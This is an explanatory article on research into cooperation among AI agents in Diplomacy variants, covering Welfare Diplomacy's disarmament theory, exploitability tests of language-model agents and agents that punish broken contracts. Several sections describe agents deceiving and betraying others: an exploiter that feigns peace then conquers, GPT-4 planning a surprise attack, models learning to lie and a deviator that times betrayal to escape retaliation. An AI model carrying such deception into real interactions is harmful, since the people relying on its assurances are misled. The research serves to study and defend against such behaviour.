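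The length of the game still matters. In a four-year version of the toy game, disarming in the first Winter brings 8 points, disarming in the last brings 5, and the vulnerable year is year 2. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* uses four-year games on the real board, which also leave players little time to punish a betrayal and recover their losses.

### Two players who want the same center

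So far each player has had a neutral center to itself. Mukobi and colleagues then attach one more home province to one of the central provinces, so that two players, $i$ and $j$, border the same neutral center. If $j$ has taken the shared center when everyone disarms in the first Winter, $j$ earns 2 points a year and $i$ earns 1, for totals of 20 and 10 over ten years. If $i$ takes the center instead, the totals are reversed.

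Theorem 2 states that both arrangements are Pareto-efficient equilibria. A three-year game is an exception, again because the others have no time to retaliate. Each of the two players would like the other to give way. If both keep ordering their units into the center, the units bounce every time. Each player then owns one center and keeps one unit, so it earns nothing until it disbands, which is much worse than conceding.

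A fairer split is possible in principle. Suppose $j$ holds the center for five years, and $i$ then builds a unit, takes over the center and disbands. Player $i$ loses one point by building the unit, so $i$ ends with 14 points and $j$ with 15. Their sum falls from 30 to 29, but their product rises from 200 to 210, so the handover lowers utilitarian welfare and raises Nash welfare. Theorem 2 doesn't show whether such a handover would be an equilibrium, and $j$ would clearly be tempted to refuse it after the five years.

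Mukobi and colleagues also considered a rule that would let players trade Welfare Points directly. Under this rule, $j$ could keep the center and give $i$ 5 points, leaving both with 15. They consulted Diplomacy players, who had mixed views on this and other additions, and adopted none of them.

They expect similar conflicts on the real map. Serbia, Rumania, Bulgaria and Greece start without an owner, and Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy are close enough to want some of them. This is plausible, since 34 centers can't be divided equally among seven players, but it is a conjecture.

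### How far the proof reaches

Theorem 1 shows that a player acting alone cannot profit from breaking a disarmament agreement on this board if the others respond in the right way. Each of these conditions matters when people or agents play Welfare Diplomacy.

The theorem doesn't cover coalitions, and a rough count of units suggests that two deviators could be a serious problem. If two of six players each keep a unit and build another, they have four units while the other four players have none. The next year they can occupy two home provinces, so only two of their victims can rearm, with two units against the deviators' four. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash equilibrium ignores joint deviations, which coalition-proofness was meant to address.

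The proof also assumes that the punishers will act. According to the appendix, the plans are not necessarily subgame perfect, because a player may earn more by leaving the punishment to others. A bystander that still owns both its centers earns 2 points a year without a unit and 1 point with one, so it gives up a point for every year it spends helping the victims. If enough bystanders don't help, the threat that protects the agreement fails. Subgame-perfect cooperation is easier to obtain when the designer of a game can add institutions such as contracts with payments, which Welfare Diplomacy lacks. According to a theorem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, such mechanisms can support any outcome of a one-round game that every player strictly prefers to one of its Nash equilibria.

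Players who are willing to punish a deviator still have to coordinate. The right response depends on where the deviator's units are, and some of the moves require two players to send units into the same province on the same turn. Mukobi and colleagues see this need for coordination as a virtue of the game, because players who can organise a joint response can disarm early and earn almost twice as much as those who wait until the last Winter, when disarming is safe without one. They also point out that the other players could give a deviator a second chance, which would preserve more welfare but require them to rebuild trust.

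All players can see the board, which helps them because no one can secretly keep an army they promised to disband. The folk theorem relies on this kind of visibility, and many real disarmament agreements lack it.

The toy board's geography favours disarmament more than the real board's does, because every player can reach every other player's neutral center within a year. In Diplomacy, England's fleets need several turns to reach Turkey, so a victim's distant friends may arrive too late. Most powers also have three home centers, so an attacker can build several units in one Winter, but so can its victims. Distance probably lengthens the period near the end of the game when a player can gain from betrayal, but Mukobi and colleagues prove nothing either way for the full map.

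### Evidence from play and from players

Mukobi and colleagues tested whether the new rules reduce conflict by having language-model agents play standard Diplomacy and Welfare Diplomacy in games of several lengths. They counted a center as stolen whenever it passed from one player to another. Agents stole centers at a much higher rate in standard Diplomacy.

Close reading of individual games also showed the difference in tone. In a standard game, Austria assured Russia that it would leave Galicia as a demilitarised zone while planning to attack Ukraine from there. In the welfare games, GPT-4 agents hardly ever tried to enter occupied territory and did not form alliances against one another.

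This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because the two groups of agents received different instructions. The prompt for Welfare Diplomacy explained the new rules and also suggested that players with strong peaceful alliances might do well to disband some of their forces. Part of the fall in stolen centers may come from that hint rather than the scoring. The count also includes centers that players gave up voluntarily, although such trades seem to have been rare.

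The agents were also unusually mild, fighting far less than human players typically do even in standard Diplomacy. In the welfare games they didn't consider rearming after their neighbours had disarmed, so the low number of thefts doesn't show that they judged attacks unprofitable. They barely bargained either. In one game, Austria announced that it would move to Serbia and Bulgaria, Turkey replied that it wanted Bulgaria too, and Austria gave way at once. The Balkans may contain the bargaining problem that Theorem 2 describes, but the agents' play did little to test this.

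Before running the experiments, Mukobi and colleagues asked human experts about the game. They posted the rules and questions on Reddit, two Diplomacy websites and several Discord servers, and offered small prizes for the best answers. The respondents generally liked the design. They predicted that players would expand and arm in the early years much as in standard Diplomacy, agree to disarm in the middle of the game, and disband heavily towards the end. They thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would reach an early agreement and never break it, and they expected betrayals late in the game.

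Some respondents foresaw another route to disarmament, one that needs no trust. Diplomacy has stalemate lines, defensive positions that no attacker can break. A player who reaches one could disband every unit it doesn't need for the line and collect points for the rest of the game, whatever the others do. Respondents also expected the new rules to help England, France, Russia and Turkey most and to hurt Austria and Germany, so they did not consider the seven powers equal, whereas the powers on the toy board are.

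None of the respondents had played the variant, and it has no community of skilled players whose games could settle the matter, but their forecast of late betrayal is compatible with the theory. In the toy game, a fully disarmed player gains nothing by rearming just before the end, because it must first give up welfare to build the unit. A player who has kept a unit for defence has already given up that welfare. In the final year it can use the unit to seize an undefended center, disband it in the last Winter and finish one point ahead, too late for anyone to respond. More players will still have such a unit when they trust one another less.

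## How is a cooperative agent tested for exploitability, and what did the test find in Welfare Diplomacy?

GPT-4 agents playing Welfare Diplomacy against copies of themselves hardly ever attempted the betrayals that Diplomacy players expected when they read the rules. To find out what a betrayal would earn, an experimenter has to make one player betray the others. This test measures exploitability, the most that a player can gain by abandoning the agents' common strategy while the others keep to it.

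Finding it requires the player's best response, which is the strategy that earns the most against what the others do. Let $\pi$ stand for the strategies of all the players, $\pi_{-i}$ for those of everyone except player $i$, and $u_i$ for the payoff that player $i$ can expect. The most that player $i$ can gain is then

$$\max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi).$$

This number is never negative, because the player can always keep the old strategy. If it is zero for every player, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

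In the earlier ten-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting in every round against an unconditional cooperator earns 50 points instead of 30, so the cooperator's exploitability is 20. The retaliating agent's exploitability is 2, because the best response to it is to defect only in the last round.

A tester who used the wrong exploiter would miss that second weakness. For example, a player that always defects earns less against the retaliating agent than a cooperator would, so the agent would seem safe. No exploiter can earn more on average than the best response, so the average gain of any particular exploiter is a lower bound on exploitability. If an exploiter gains on average, the agents are exploitable, but they may still be exploitable by a better one if it doesn't.

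The exploiter's gain can also differ from the harm it does. When a player always defects against an unconditional cooperator, it gains 20 points and its partner loses 30. In a two-player zero-sum game the two amounts are always equal, so researchers can describe exploitability as how badly an agent does against the opponent that harms it most. In Welfare Diplomacy, an exploiter could gain very little and still do great harm to its neighbours.

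### Searching for the worst opponent

In a small game, a computer can find the best response by working through every possible course of play. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that this is impossible in large games. Welfare Diplomacy is especially hard to search because a ten-year game has thirty regular turns, each player gives orders to all its units at once, and players can write whatever they like to each other between turns.

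Timbers and colleagues therefore trained an opponent to approximate the best response. They combined search, which looks ahead through possible moves, with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which moves bring a reward. In games small enough to check, their estimate converged to the true exploitability. In large games, their opponent learned to exploit both weak and strong agents, including one built with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for mastering board games. *ApproxED* (2023) used learned best responses to adjust the players' strategies, reducing the estimated exploitability to approach an equilibrium.

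In the best-known success of a trained exploiter, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*) trained opponents that won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo, a leading Go program, running at superhuman settings. These opponents won by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well, and human experts could learn to do the same without a computer's help. The core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. An agent that is superhuman against ordinary opponents can therefore still lose to a specialised one, and training against a known attack may not remove the weakness.

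### A score for one exploiter or two

Mukobi and colleagues wanted to test betrayal by pairs as well as by single players. They wrote an exploiter strategy, put it in the seats of a chosen coalition $C$, and left the ordinary agents in all the other seats. Their score for coalitions of size $k$ is

$$E = \max_{C \in \mathcal{C}^k} \; \min_{i \in C} \left( u_i(\pi_{-C}, \pi_C^{\mathrm{Exp}}) - u_i(\pi) \right),$$

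where $\mathcal{C}^k$ is the list of coalitions they tried. The expression in brackets is what player $i$ gains when the members of $C$ exploit the others instead of playing like them. For each coalition, the score keeps the gain of its least successful member. It then takes the highest of these numbers over all the coalitions tested.

The least successful member matters because that player would be the first to refuse. Aumann's strong equilibrium likewise counts a joint deviation only if every member gains. A positive score means that at least one tested coalition had a plan that benefited every member.

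This choice can make two exploiters look less dangerous than one. In this invented example, A, B and C are three of the seven powers, and each power's gain is its total minus its total in a peaceful game.

| Exploiters | Centers at the end | Points gained | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| B alone | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| A and B | 12 and 8 | 11 and 6 | 6 |
| A and C | 15 and 4 | 16 and −2 | −2 |

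The score is 15 for single exploiters and 6 for pairs. The lower score for pairs reflects that the weaker partner has less to gain, and does not show that the victims are harmed less. A and B together gain 17 points and hold 20 of the 34 centers, which leaves 14 for the other five players. When A exploits alone, the other six still have 20 centers between them.

### The agents and their self-play scores

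Mukobi and colleagues tested six language models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4, a "base" version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and Claude Instant 1.2, and Meta's Llama 2. Each model played five games against copies of itself. Each game lasted ten years, with three rounds of messages per turn. Larger samples were too expensive because the prompts for most games totaled more than three million tokens, or word fragments.

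Besides the rules, the prompt included instructions for each agent to maximise its own points and not to worry about having more than the others. It also included a warning that players would need some military power to enforce agreements and defend themselves. The instructions for private reasoning included the line "Do not romanticize things, be realistic." An agent could see the orders from the last three turns, but knew about earlier conversations only from summaries of under 150 words each.

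To score a game, Mukobi and colleagues calculated the root Nash welfare (the seventh root of the product) of the powers' Welfare Points per year. Their fixed plan for immediate disarmament, with five centers for six powers and four for Italy, sets the best possible score at

$$(5^6 \times 4)^{1/7} \approx 4.84 \text{ points a year.}$$

Welfare Diplomacy used a policy that picks its moves at random as a lower benchmark. GPT-4 scored highest, and Claude 2.0 also beat random play. Many of the other agents did no better than random or worse, and Claude Instant 1.2 came last. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's introduction that most of the agents achieve high welfare.

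Random play is a tougher benchmark than it sounds, because a player that builds and disbands units without a plan often has fewer units than centers and earns points for the difference. If just one player keeps a unit for every center throughout the game, that player earns no points, and the product of all seven players' scores is zero.

The low scores were not mainly due to garbled output. Mukobi and colleagues calculated a "basic proficiency" score, the average of three fractions: replies a program could read, orders that were legal, and centers that had an owner. Most models scored well on it, but they used their legal moves very differently. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 disarmed steadily, while Llama 2 captured no new centers and seemed to alternate between disbanding and building large numbers of units.

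A sample position in the paper's appendix shows how the powers can lose welfare without any betrayal. By autumn 1903, the third year, the seven powers had only 12 units in total, but six of the 34 centers still had no owner. France could have taken two of them, Spain with an adjacent army and Portugal with an adjacent fleet. Instead, it announced that the army would stay where it was and the fleet would sail to the North Atlantic, a move it described as defensive. With six centers unclaimed, the group missed out on six points a year. After two years, the powers' points gave a root Nash welfare of about 1.6 a year.

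The gap between an agent's score and 4.84 partly reflects how badly it plays Diplomacy, because even an agent that is entirely willing to cooperate may fail to notice that a territory such as Spain is unoccupied.

### Messages and prompts

The agents cooperated better when they could talk. Root Nash welfare was much lower in games without messages and tended to rise with the number of message rounds per turn. Basic proficiency hardly changed, so the silent agents were still making legal moves and occupying centers. They presumably lacked a way to reassure each other before disarming.

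*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* found a similar effect with a much newer model, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. Its seven agents achieved higher Nash welfare when they exchanged real messages than when they were silent or received only greetings with a random number attached, so the content of the messages mattered.

In further games, some of the powers wrote in English and the others in German, French or Arabic, and a translation system converted the messages between them. Average and Nash welfare stayed fairly stable, while failed orders and clashes between units varied more. In 46 messages, the translation turned "disarmament" into its opposite. Games with more of these errors tended to have more clashes (a correlation of 0.34), but their welfare was practically the same. The correlation doesn't establish that the errors caused the clashes, but the results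 suggest that peace among these agents didn't depend on the exact wording of a promise.

Changing the prompt had less consistent effects. Mukobi and colleagues made eleven separate changes, mostly using Claude Instant 1.2 because it was cheap. In one they removed the private reasoning, and in another the advice about balancing armies against welfare. In a third they renamed Welfare Points "Oppression Points" and told the agents that the points measured how much a power had invested in controlling its citizens. Some changes raised Claude Instant's Nash welfare, perhaps because a shorter prompt confused it less, but none brought it up to the level of random play. When Mukobi and colleagues tried some of the changes on Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, welfare stayed the same or fell. They had designed the original prompt around GPT-4, which gave that model an advantage in the comparison.

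### An exploiter in three phases

Mukobi and colleagues first tried to create an exploiter by instructing language models to exploit the other players. This worked much less well than using an existing policy that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to play standard Diplomacy without messages. The policy was good at taking centers but did not account for Welfare Points, so Mukobi and colleagues combined it with GPT-4.

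The exploiter begins the game as an ordinary GPT-4 agent, negotiating and disarming like the others. The conquest policy takes over its moves when the other players have ten or fewer units in total or after three years, whichever comes first. Once the exploiter has captured more than ten centers, or when two years remain, GPT-4 takes over again and disbands its units to collect points from the enlarged territory.

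In a ten-year game, the conquest therefore starts no later than 1904 and ends by the close of 1908, though it can start earlier if the others disarm quickly. In the sample position from 1903, five of the seven powers had two units each, and for each of those five, the other powers had exactly ten units combined. An exploiter playing any of the five would already have started attacking its neighbours.

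This timing exploits the same weakness as the deviator in the toy game, which attacks while its victims have no units. On the toy board, though, the victims rearm the following Winter and take everything back. The exploiter's plan leaves five years or more for conquest, unless the exploiter passes ten centers sooner, and it benefits the exploiter only if the victims do not organise a response in that time.

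For the tests with one exploiter, Mukobi and colleagues used England, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey in turn. They left out Austria and also Russia, which starts with an extra center. For the tests with two exploiters, they picked five of the 21 possible pairs. The powers in each pair don't border each other, as with England and Turkey, because they didn't expect neighbouring exploiters to coordinate their attacks.

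A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. Pairs of exploiters conquered more of the map but got a lower score, because they had to share the territory and the score counts only the less successful partner. The exploiters were not designed to work together. A pair that planned its attacks jointly, or whose members both lied to the same victim, might have done considerably better.

When exploiters filled all seven seats, they began to disarm as GPT-4 does, then rearmed and fought over the whole board. Their root Nash welfare was lower than that of seven ordinary GPT-4 agents. This strategy benefits an exploiter when the other players are peaceful, but lowers the group's welfare when everyone uses it.

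### How the victims responded

Mukobi and colleagues examined two games in which the exploiters did especially well against GPT-4. In one, Germany was the exploiter, and by the spring of 1905 it had captured one of England's home centers and built three new units. England, which had no units left, wrote in its private reasoning that it was heartening to see Germany and the other powers upholding their non-aggression pacts. France had a single army in Marseilles, which it ordered to stay put, and told Germany that it was glad to see their peaceful coexistence continue.

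That Winter, after Germany had also taken a center from France, Austria wrote that Germany's aggression was worrying but that Germany did not appear to be a direct threat. It then disbanded its only remaining unit to earn another point, calling this a risk it was willing to take. It also wrote that it needed to stay competitive with France, which had the most points, although according to the prompt the ranking didn't matter.

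In the other game, France and Russia were the exploiters. In the autumn of 1905, Germany saw French units on its border and expected its alliances to provide enough support if an attack came. It kept all its units in place as a sign of peace, and France moved into Munich. On the same turn, Russia drove an Austrian unit out of Budapest, one of Austria's home centers. Austria replied that the move was unexpected but that the two powers could continue to coexist peacefully. It disbanded its fleet in Trieste and urged everyone else to disarm. A year later Russia captured Turkey's last center, and Turkey concluded that it had maximised its welfare by disbanding all its units.

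Disbanding a last unit can be reasonable. If Austria, in the game against Germany, had kept its unit from the Winter of 1905 and disbanded it in the final Winter of 1910, the unit would have lowered its score by five points. Losing a center in the autumn of 1906 would also have lowered its score by five points by the end of the game, so the unit would have had to save at least one center straight away to make up for those points. A lone unit could do little against a power that was building three at a time, but several powers rearming together could have done much more.

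The stronger evidence of weakness is that the victims hardly tried to do this. Mukobi and colleagues report that the agents left plausible targets undefended, disarmed next to openly aggressive neighbours, and made no specific plans with other players for a joint defence. They also kept describing the exploiters as peaceful long after the attacks had begun. The deterrent that the disarmament equilibria depend on was absent.

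From this, Mukobi and colleagues conclude that the models lack the ability to punish defectors, but their own transcripts from standard Diplomacy suggest that the models can at least notice danger. When France and Germany each offered an alliance to GPT-4, which was playing England, it immediately looked for ulterior motives. It suspected that Germany wanted to send it into the English Channel in order to take French territory, and it decided to play along while preparing a surprise attack. The same model could evidently be suspicious when the game and the prompt called for it. In the welfare game, six agents had spent years congratulating each other on their commitment to peace, and each new prompt contained summaries of those congratulations. Those summaries may have contributed as much to the agents' failure to notice danger as any lack of skill.

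The limited record of past moves may also have contributed. The list of orders shown to agents covered only the last three turns, or one year, so an agent could no longer see how a neighbour had acquired a center two years earlier. *DSGBench*, which reused the Welfare Diplomacy prompts with models from 2024, reports that agents often failed to remember key events consistently and fell into repetitive strategies that a more adaptive opponent could exploit.

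### How reliable are the scores?

There is good evidence that a single exploiter could profit. The transcripts show captured capitals and passive victims, and one success is enough to prove that the agents are vulnerable. It is much less certain how much an exploiter could gain and which models were most exploitable.

Each exploiter or pair of exploiters played only one game against each model. Mukobi and colleagues compared the points that exploiter or pair scored with the average for the same power over five self-play games. Their error bars include the variation among the self-play games but not the luck in the single game with exploiters, so they are too narrow, as the paper acknowledges.

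The highest of five noisy results is biased upward. Suppose that exploiting brought no real gain and that luck alone moved each exploiter's result, with a standard deviation of one point a year. If the results were independent and normally distributed, the best of five single exploiters would still show an average gain of about 1.2 points a year, and the best of five pairs, judged by the less successful partner, would show about 0.4. Luck alone would therefore produce a higher score for single exploiters than for pairs, which is the pattern Mukobi and colleagues found. Their explanation, that two exploiters have to share the map, is probably also right, but five single games aren't enough to separate that effect from the bias.

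Although luck may have inflated the reported scores, the exploiter's limitations bias them downward, so the agents' true exploitability may be well above them. The exploiter follows fixed rules about when to attack and when to stop, and its conquest policy was trained on a game with different scoring. A better exploiter could wait until a particular neighbour was defenceless, or keep one alliance while breaking another.

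Comparisons between models have a more basic problem, because the exploiter is partly GPT-4 whichever model it plays against. If a weak model earns 1 point a year in self-play, an ordinary, peaceful GPT-4 agent in one of its seats might earn 2.5 just by claiming empty centers and disbanding sensibly. If the exploiter earns 4 in that seat, the score is 3, but only 1.5 of those points come from conquest. All 3 points count under the formal definition, since any profitable change of strategy shows that the players weren't in equilibrium. But the score is twice as high as it should be as a measure of how easily an aggressor can take advantage of the weak model. Putting a peaceful GPT-4 agent in the same seat would have shown how much to subtract. The problem doesn't arise for GPT-4 itself, because the exploiter and the agent it replaces begin with the same play.

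The paper presents most of its scores in bar charts and gives few exact values in the text. It also doesn't report how much the victims lost to exploitation, which would matter more than the exploiter's gain to someone deciding whether to deploy such an agent. That loss would have been easy to calculate from the same games by comparing the six victims' average points with and without an exploiter.

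### Tests with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the exploiter test with models from 2025 or 2026. The Gemma 4 games of 2026 had the same model in all seven seats and no exploiter. In *DSGBench*, the models played against built-in programs or GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and no opponent was designed to betray peaceful neighbours. The Gemma 4 games suggest that newer models play the opening better. In a sample position from those games, the powers owned 32 of the 34 centers at the end of the first year, whereas the powers in the 2023 sample owned 28 in the third year. Both are single positions, and better expansion doesn't imply better defence.

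Other recent work has used standard Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built software that lets any language model play the game with full negotiation and without special training. Larger models performed best in their experiments, but smaller ones still played adequately. In a contest among newer models, described in Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), the most successful players learned to lie to the others and betray them.

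These results could mean either more or less exploitation in Welfare Diplomacy. A model that can plan a betrayal may also be better at anticipating one, and might not disarm next to a neighbour that has just taken Munich. But it would also be a more dangerous exploiter. In 2023, language models were too poor at conquest to serve as exploiters without a specialised program, but that may no longer be true. An exploiter that wrote its own messages could reassure its victims while moving its armies against them, which a conquest policy trained without messages never learned to do.

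Cost is less of an obstacle to repeated testing than it was for Mukobi and colleagues, who had to play whole games. Duffy and colleagues describe a method for returning to a key moment in a game and examining it repeatedly. Using this method on the turn when an exploiter first attacks could produce dozens of responses to the same betrayal for the cost of a few full games. Researchers could then estimate how often the victims rearm, which they can't do from a single game per exploiter.

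## Can punishing broken agreements protect those who keep them?

The GPT-4 agents in Welfare Diplomacy hardly resisted exploiters, so we can't tell from those games how much punishment would have protected them. Kramár and colleagues ran a more direct test in standard Diplomacy. They programmed agents to retaliate whenever a partner broke an agreement. They then tested these agents against a deviator, an agent that makes an agreement and breaks it when it would gain by doing so, and looked for the way of betraying them that gained the deviator the most.

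### Contracts that a program can check

The agents in this experiment sign contracts instead of exchanging sentences. Each contract restricts the orders two players may give their units on the next turn. In one example, Red may not move its unit from the Ruhr to Burgundy and must move another from Piedmont to Marseilles, while Green must move a unit from Brest to Gascony. A contract between players $i$ and $j$ is a pair $(R_i, R_j)$, where $R_i$ is the set of moves player $i$ may make and $R_j$ is the set player $j$ may make. A player who makes any other move has broken the contract.

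This makes a breach easy to recognise, because a program only has to check whether a move is in the set, whereas players who negotiate in ordinary language can argue about what they promised. But each contract covers only two players and a single turn, so nobody can promise to stay disarmed for five years.

Kramár and colleagues gave the agents two ways to reach a contract. In the Mutual Proposal protocol, each pair of players can make only one contract, a peace agreement, which takes effect if both propose it. A player breaks the peace by trying to move into a province the partner occupies, by entering or holding a supply center the partner owns, or by helping another unit to do either. One player can be at peace with several others at once.

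In the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract specifies the exact orders for every unit on both sides. Each player may propose one contract to each of the other six players. Everyone then picks a single contract from those they have proposed or received, and two players have a deal only if they pick the same one. A player can also signal that they would accept either of the two contracts that they and another player have proposed to each other. Since nobody can have more than one partner per turn, a player who proposes a greedy contract will probably lose the partner to someone with a better offer.

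### How the agents choose a deal

Kramár and colleagues took agents that played Diplomacy without communicating and added the ability to negotiate, leaving their two neural networks unchanged. One network suggests plausible moves for a position, and the other estimates each player's chance of winning from it. Both learned first from records of human games and then by reinforcement learning. To choose a move, an agent samples candidates, simulates what the other players might do, and picks the candidate that gives it the best estimated chance of winning after that turn.

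The agent simulates the next turn many times with and without a peace contract, and proposes the contract if its own chance of winning is higher on average with it.

Exact plans are harder because the players have between $10^{21}$ and $10^{64}$ legal moves on a turn. The agent therefore samples promising moves for itself and a possible partner, combines them into candidate contracts and scores each one. The score comes from the Nash bargaining solution, a standard answer in game theory to the question of which deal two bargainers should reach. Let $d_i$ and $d_j$ be the two players' chances of winning under a deal, and $d_i^0$ and $d_j^0$ their chances without one. Among the deals that leave neither player worse off, the solution is the one with the highest value of

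$$(d_i - d_i^0)(d_j - d_j^0).$$

This is the Nash welfare of the two bargainers, with the no-deal outcome as the fallback level. The solution never selects a deal if another one would be better for both, and it gives both players the same payoff if their positions are symmetric. It also favours balanced deals, which a partner is more likely to accept.

A player's fallback depends on what other partners would offer. In the invented example below, A has a 10 percent chance of winning without a deal and B has a 20 percent chance. The last column shows how the scores change if B could raise its chance to 23 percent by dealing with a third player instead.

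| Deal | A's chance | B's chance | Product of gains | Product if B has the other offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 16% | 22% | 6 × 2 = 12 | B refuses |
| Balanced | 14% | 24% | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Favours B | 12% | 26% | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

The balanced deal would score highest if not for the other offer, which means A has to propose the deal that favours B. The agents estimate such fallbacks by simulating negotiations among all seven players and repeatedly updating what each one could get elsewhere.

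In all three deals, A's and B's chances add up to 38 percent, compared with 30 percent without a deal. The extra 8 percentage points come from the other five players, whose losses the calculation leaves out.

### When some agents break their word

Kramár and colleagues first mixed these negotiators with silent agents that used the same networks, and ran 10,000 games with each mix. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the silent agents when they used exact plans, and up to 56 percent more often when they used peace contracts. Their advantage grew as their number increased, because each had more possible partners.

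These negotiators always keep their contracts and assume that everyone else does too. Kramár and colleagues put two kinds of deviator among them. The Simple Deviator signs contracts like the others but then chooses its move as if it had signed nothing. The Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract and compares its best move overall with the best move the contract allows. It breaks the contract whenever it expects that doing so will give it even a slightly better chance of winning.

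Both did better than the honest negotiators, and the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often. It benefits from knowing what its partner will do, since a signed contract under Propose-Choose shows it exactly where the partner's units will go. It also goes unpunished, because the honest negotiators don't react to a breach and may sign another contract with it on the next turn.

### Refusing to deal and fighting back

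Kramár and colleagues built two agents that negotiate honestly until a partner breaks a contract with them, then treat that partner differently for the rest of the game.

Once a deviator cheats a Binary Negotiator, that negotiator makes no more contracts with it. A deviator who has cheated everyone is then in much the same position as a silent agent, and negotiators have the largest advantage over silent agents when there are many negotiators. Consistent with this, Binary Negotiators did better than Conditional Deviators in some mixes and greatly reduced the deviators' advantage in the others, but deviators could still win more often when there were few Binary Negotiators.

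The Sanctioning Agent also tries to make the deviator lose. If $V_i$ is its own estimated chance of winning and $V_j$ the deviator's, it chooses the move with the highest value of

$$V_i - \alpha V_j.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight the agent gives to hurting the deviator. At 0, the agent doesn't retaliate. Kramár and colleagues used 1, which gives equal weight to hurting the deviator and improving the agent's own chance of winning. If several players have broken contracts with the agent, it subtracts all their chances of winning from its own.

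Suppose one move gives the agent a 15 percent chance of winning and the deviator 20 percent, while another gives the agent 13 percent and the deviator 10 percent. An agent that maximizes only its own chance of winning picks the first move. The Sanctioning Agent subtracts the deviator's chance from its own, which gives 15 − 20 = −5 for the first move and 13 − 10 = 3 for the second, so it picks the second. It gives up 2 percentage points of its own chance to lower the deviator's by 10. The other five players together gain the 12 points that these two lose, without giving up anything to punish the deviator.

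Sanctioning protected agents better than refusing to deal. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent. The protection depends on that majority, and punishing hurts the punisher more as more players break their contracts. Among themselves, both kinds of defensive agent play exactly like the original negotiators, so they keep the benefits of negotiation as long as nobody cheats.

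### A deviator that waits for the right moment

The Conditional Deviator is an easy opponent for a Sanctioning Agent because it breaks contracts even for tiny gains, which turns other players against it early. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a Learned Deviator that keeps its contracts until a turn when the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and the others' power to retaliate is below another. From then on, it plays like the Conditional Deviator.

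The immediate gain is the difference between the deviator's chance of winning with its best unrestricted move and with its best move within the contract. To measure the others' power to retaliate, the deviator takes its strongest contract partner, $j$, and calculates

$$\psi = \min(V_j,\; 1 - V_i - V_j),$$

where $V_i$ is now the deviator's own chance of winning. If the deviator has a 20 percent chance and its partner 25, $\psi$ is 25 percent and betrayal is dangerous. If the deviator has 60 percent and the partner 5, $\psi$ is only 5 percent because the partner is too weak to do much. It is also 5 percent if the deviator has 60 and the partner 35, for a different reason. The partner is then the deviator's only serious rival and has every reason to attack it anyway, so a breach provokes little extra hostility.

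Kramár and colleagues tried many combinations of the two thresholds, each in more than 40,000 games with one Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents. The best settings produced these results:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
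| Games won among those with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |

An edge of 1.7 percent is tiny. It means that in a thousand games with one winner each, the deviator would win about 145 and each Sanctioning Agent about 142.5. The true edge may be even smaller, because chance alone would typically move the ratio of wins by about 1.4 percent in 40,000 such games, and choosing the best of many settings favours lucky results. But sanctioning can't push the best deviator's edge below zero, because a deviator with thresholds strict enough to rule out every breach plays exactly like its opponents.

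The 53 percent of wins after a breach may also overstate how much cheating helps. The deviator breaks agreements mostly when its partners can do little about it, and it would presumably have won many of those games without cheating.

The Learned Deviator waits until about four-fifths of the game has passed before breaking an agreement. Kramár and colleagues note that human players also tend to keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game. Repeated-game theory also suggests that agreements are vulnerable at this stage.

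A stronger deviator might do better. This one has only two adjustable numbers, and it acts alone.

### Who would keep on punishing?

Kramár and colleagues made the Sanctioning Agents' threat credible by designing the agents to change goals when another player breaks an agreement. A Sanctioning Agent then hurts that player even when doing so lowers its own chance of winning.

Sanctioning Agents that could learn to change their behavior would have two reasons to do so. They could gain slightly by breaking contracts themselves, as the Learned Deviator does, and they could avoid the losses from punishing by leaving it to others. Kramár and colleagues examined both possibilities and found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only near an equilibrium. While almost all agents keep their contracts, an agent gains little by giving up punishment because it rarely has to punish anyone. It gains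 more when breaches become common, which is also when the group most needs punishment.

Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, warn that such incentives can gradually erode cooperation. They suggest having the same players meet in many games or adding a system that tracks reputations. In the experiment, a deviator starts every game with a clean record, and only the partner it has betrayed retaliates. Players with whom it has kept every contract still trust it.

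The experiment also can't show whether keeping agreements raises the players' combined welfare. It used standard Diplomacy and counted wins, so their combined success would have stayed the same even if all seven had kept every contract. Sanctioning made the agents more honest, but the agreements they kept could include plans to eliminate a neighbouring player.

Applying the method to Welfare Diplomacy would raise a further difficulty, because if a Learned Deviator's neighbours had all disarmed, they would have little power to retaliate for most of the game, not just towards the end.

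### What happens when language models can punish

The Sanctioning Agents had no choice about punishing, but researchers have also tested whether language models choose to punish in public goods games, where each player decides how much money to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool and divides it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping their money. In human experiments, contributions usually start at about half of what players could give and then decline. They tend to rise when players can pay to punish each other.

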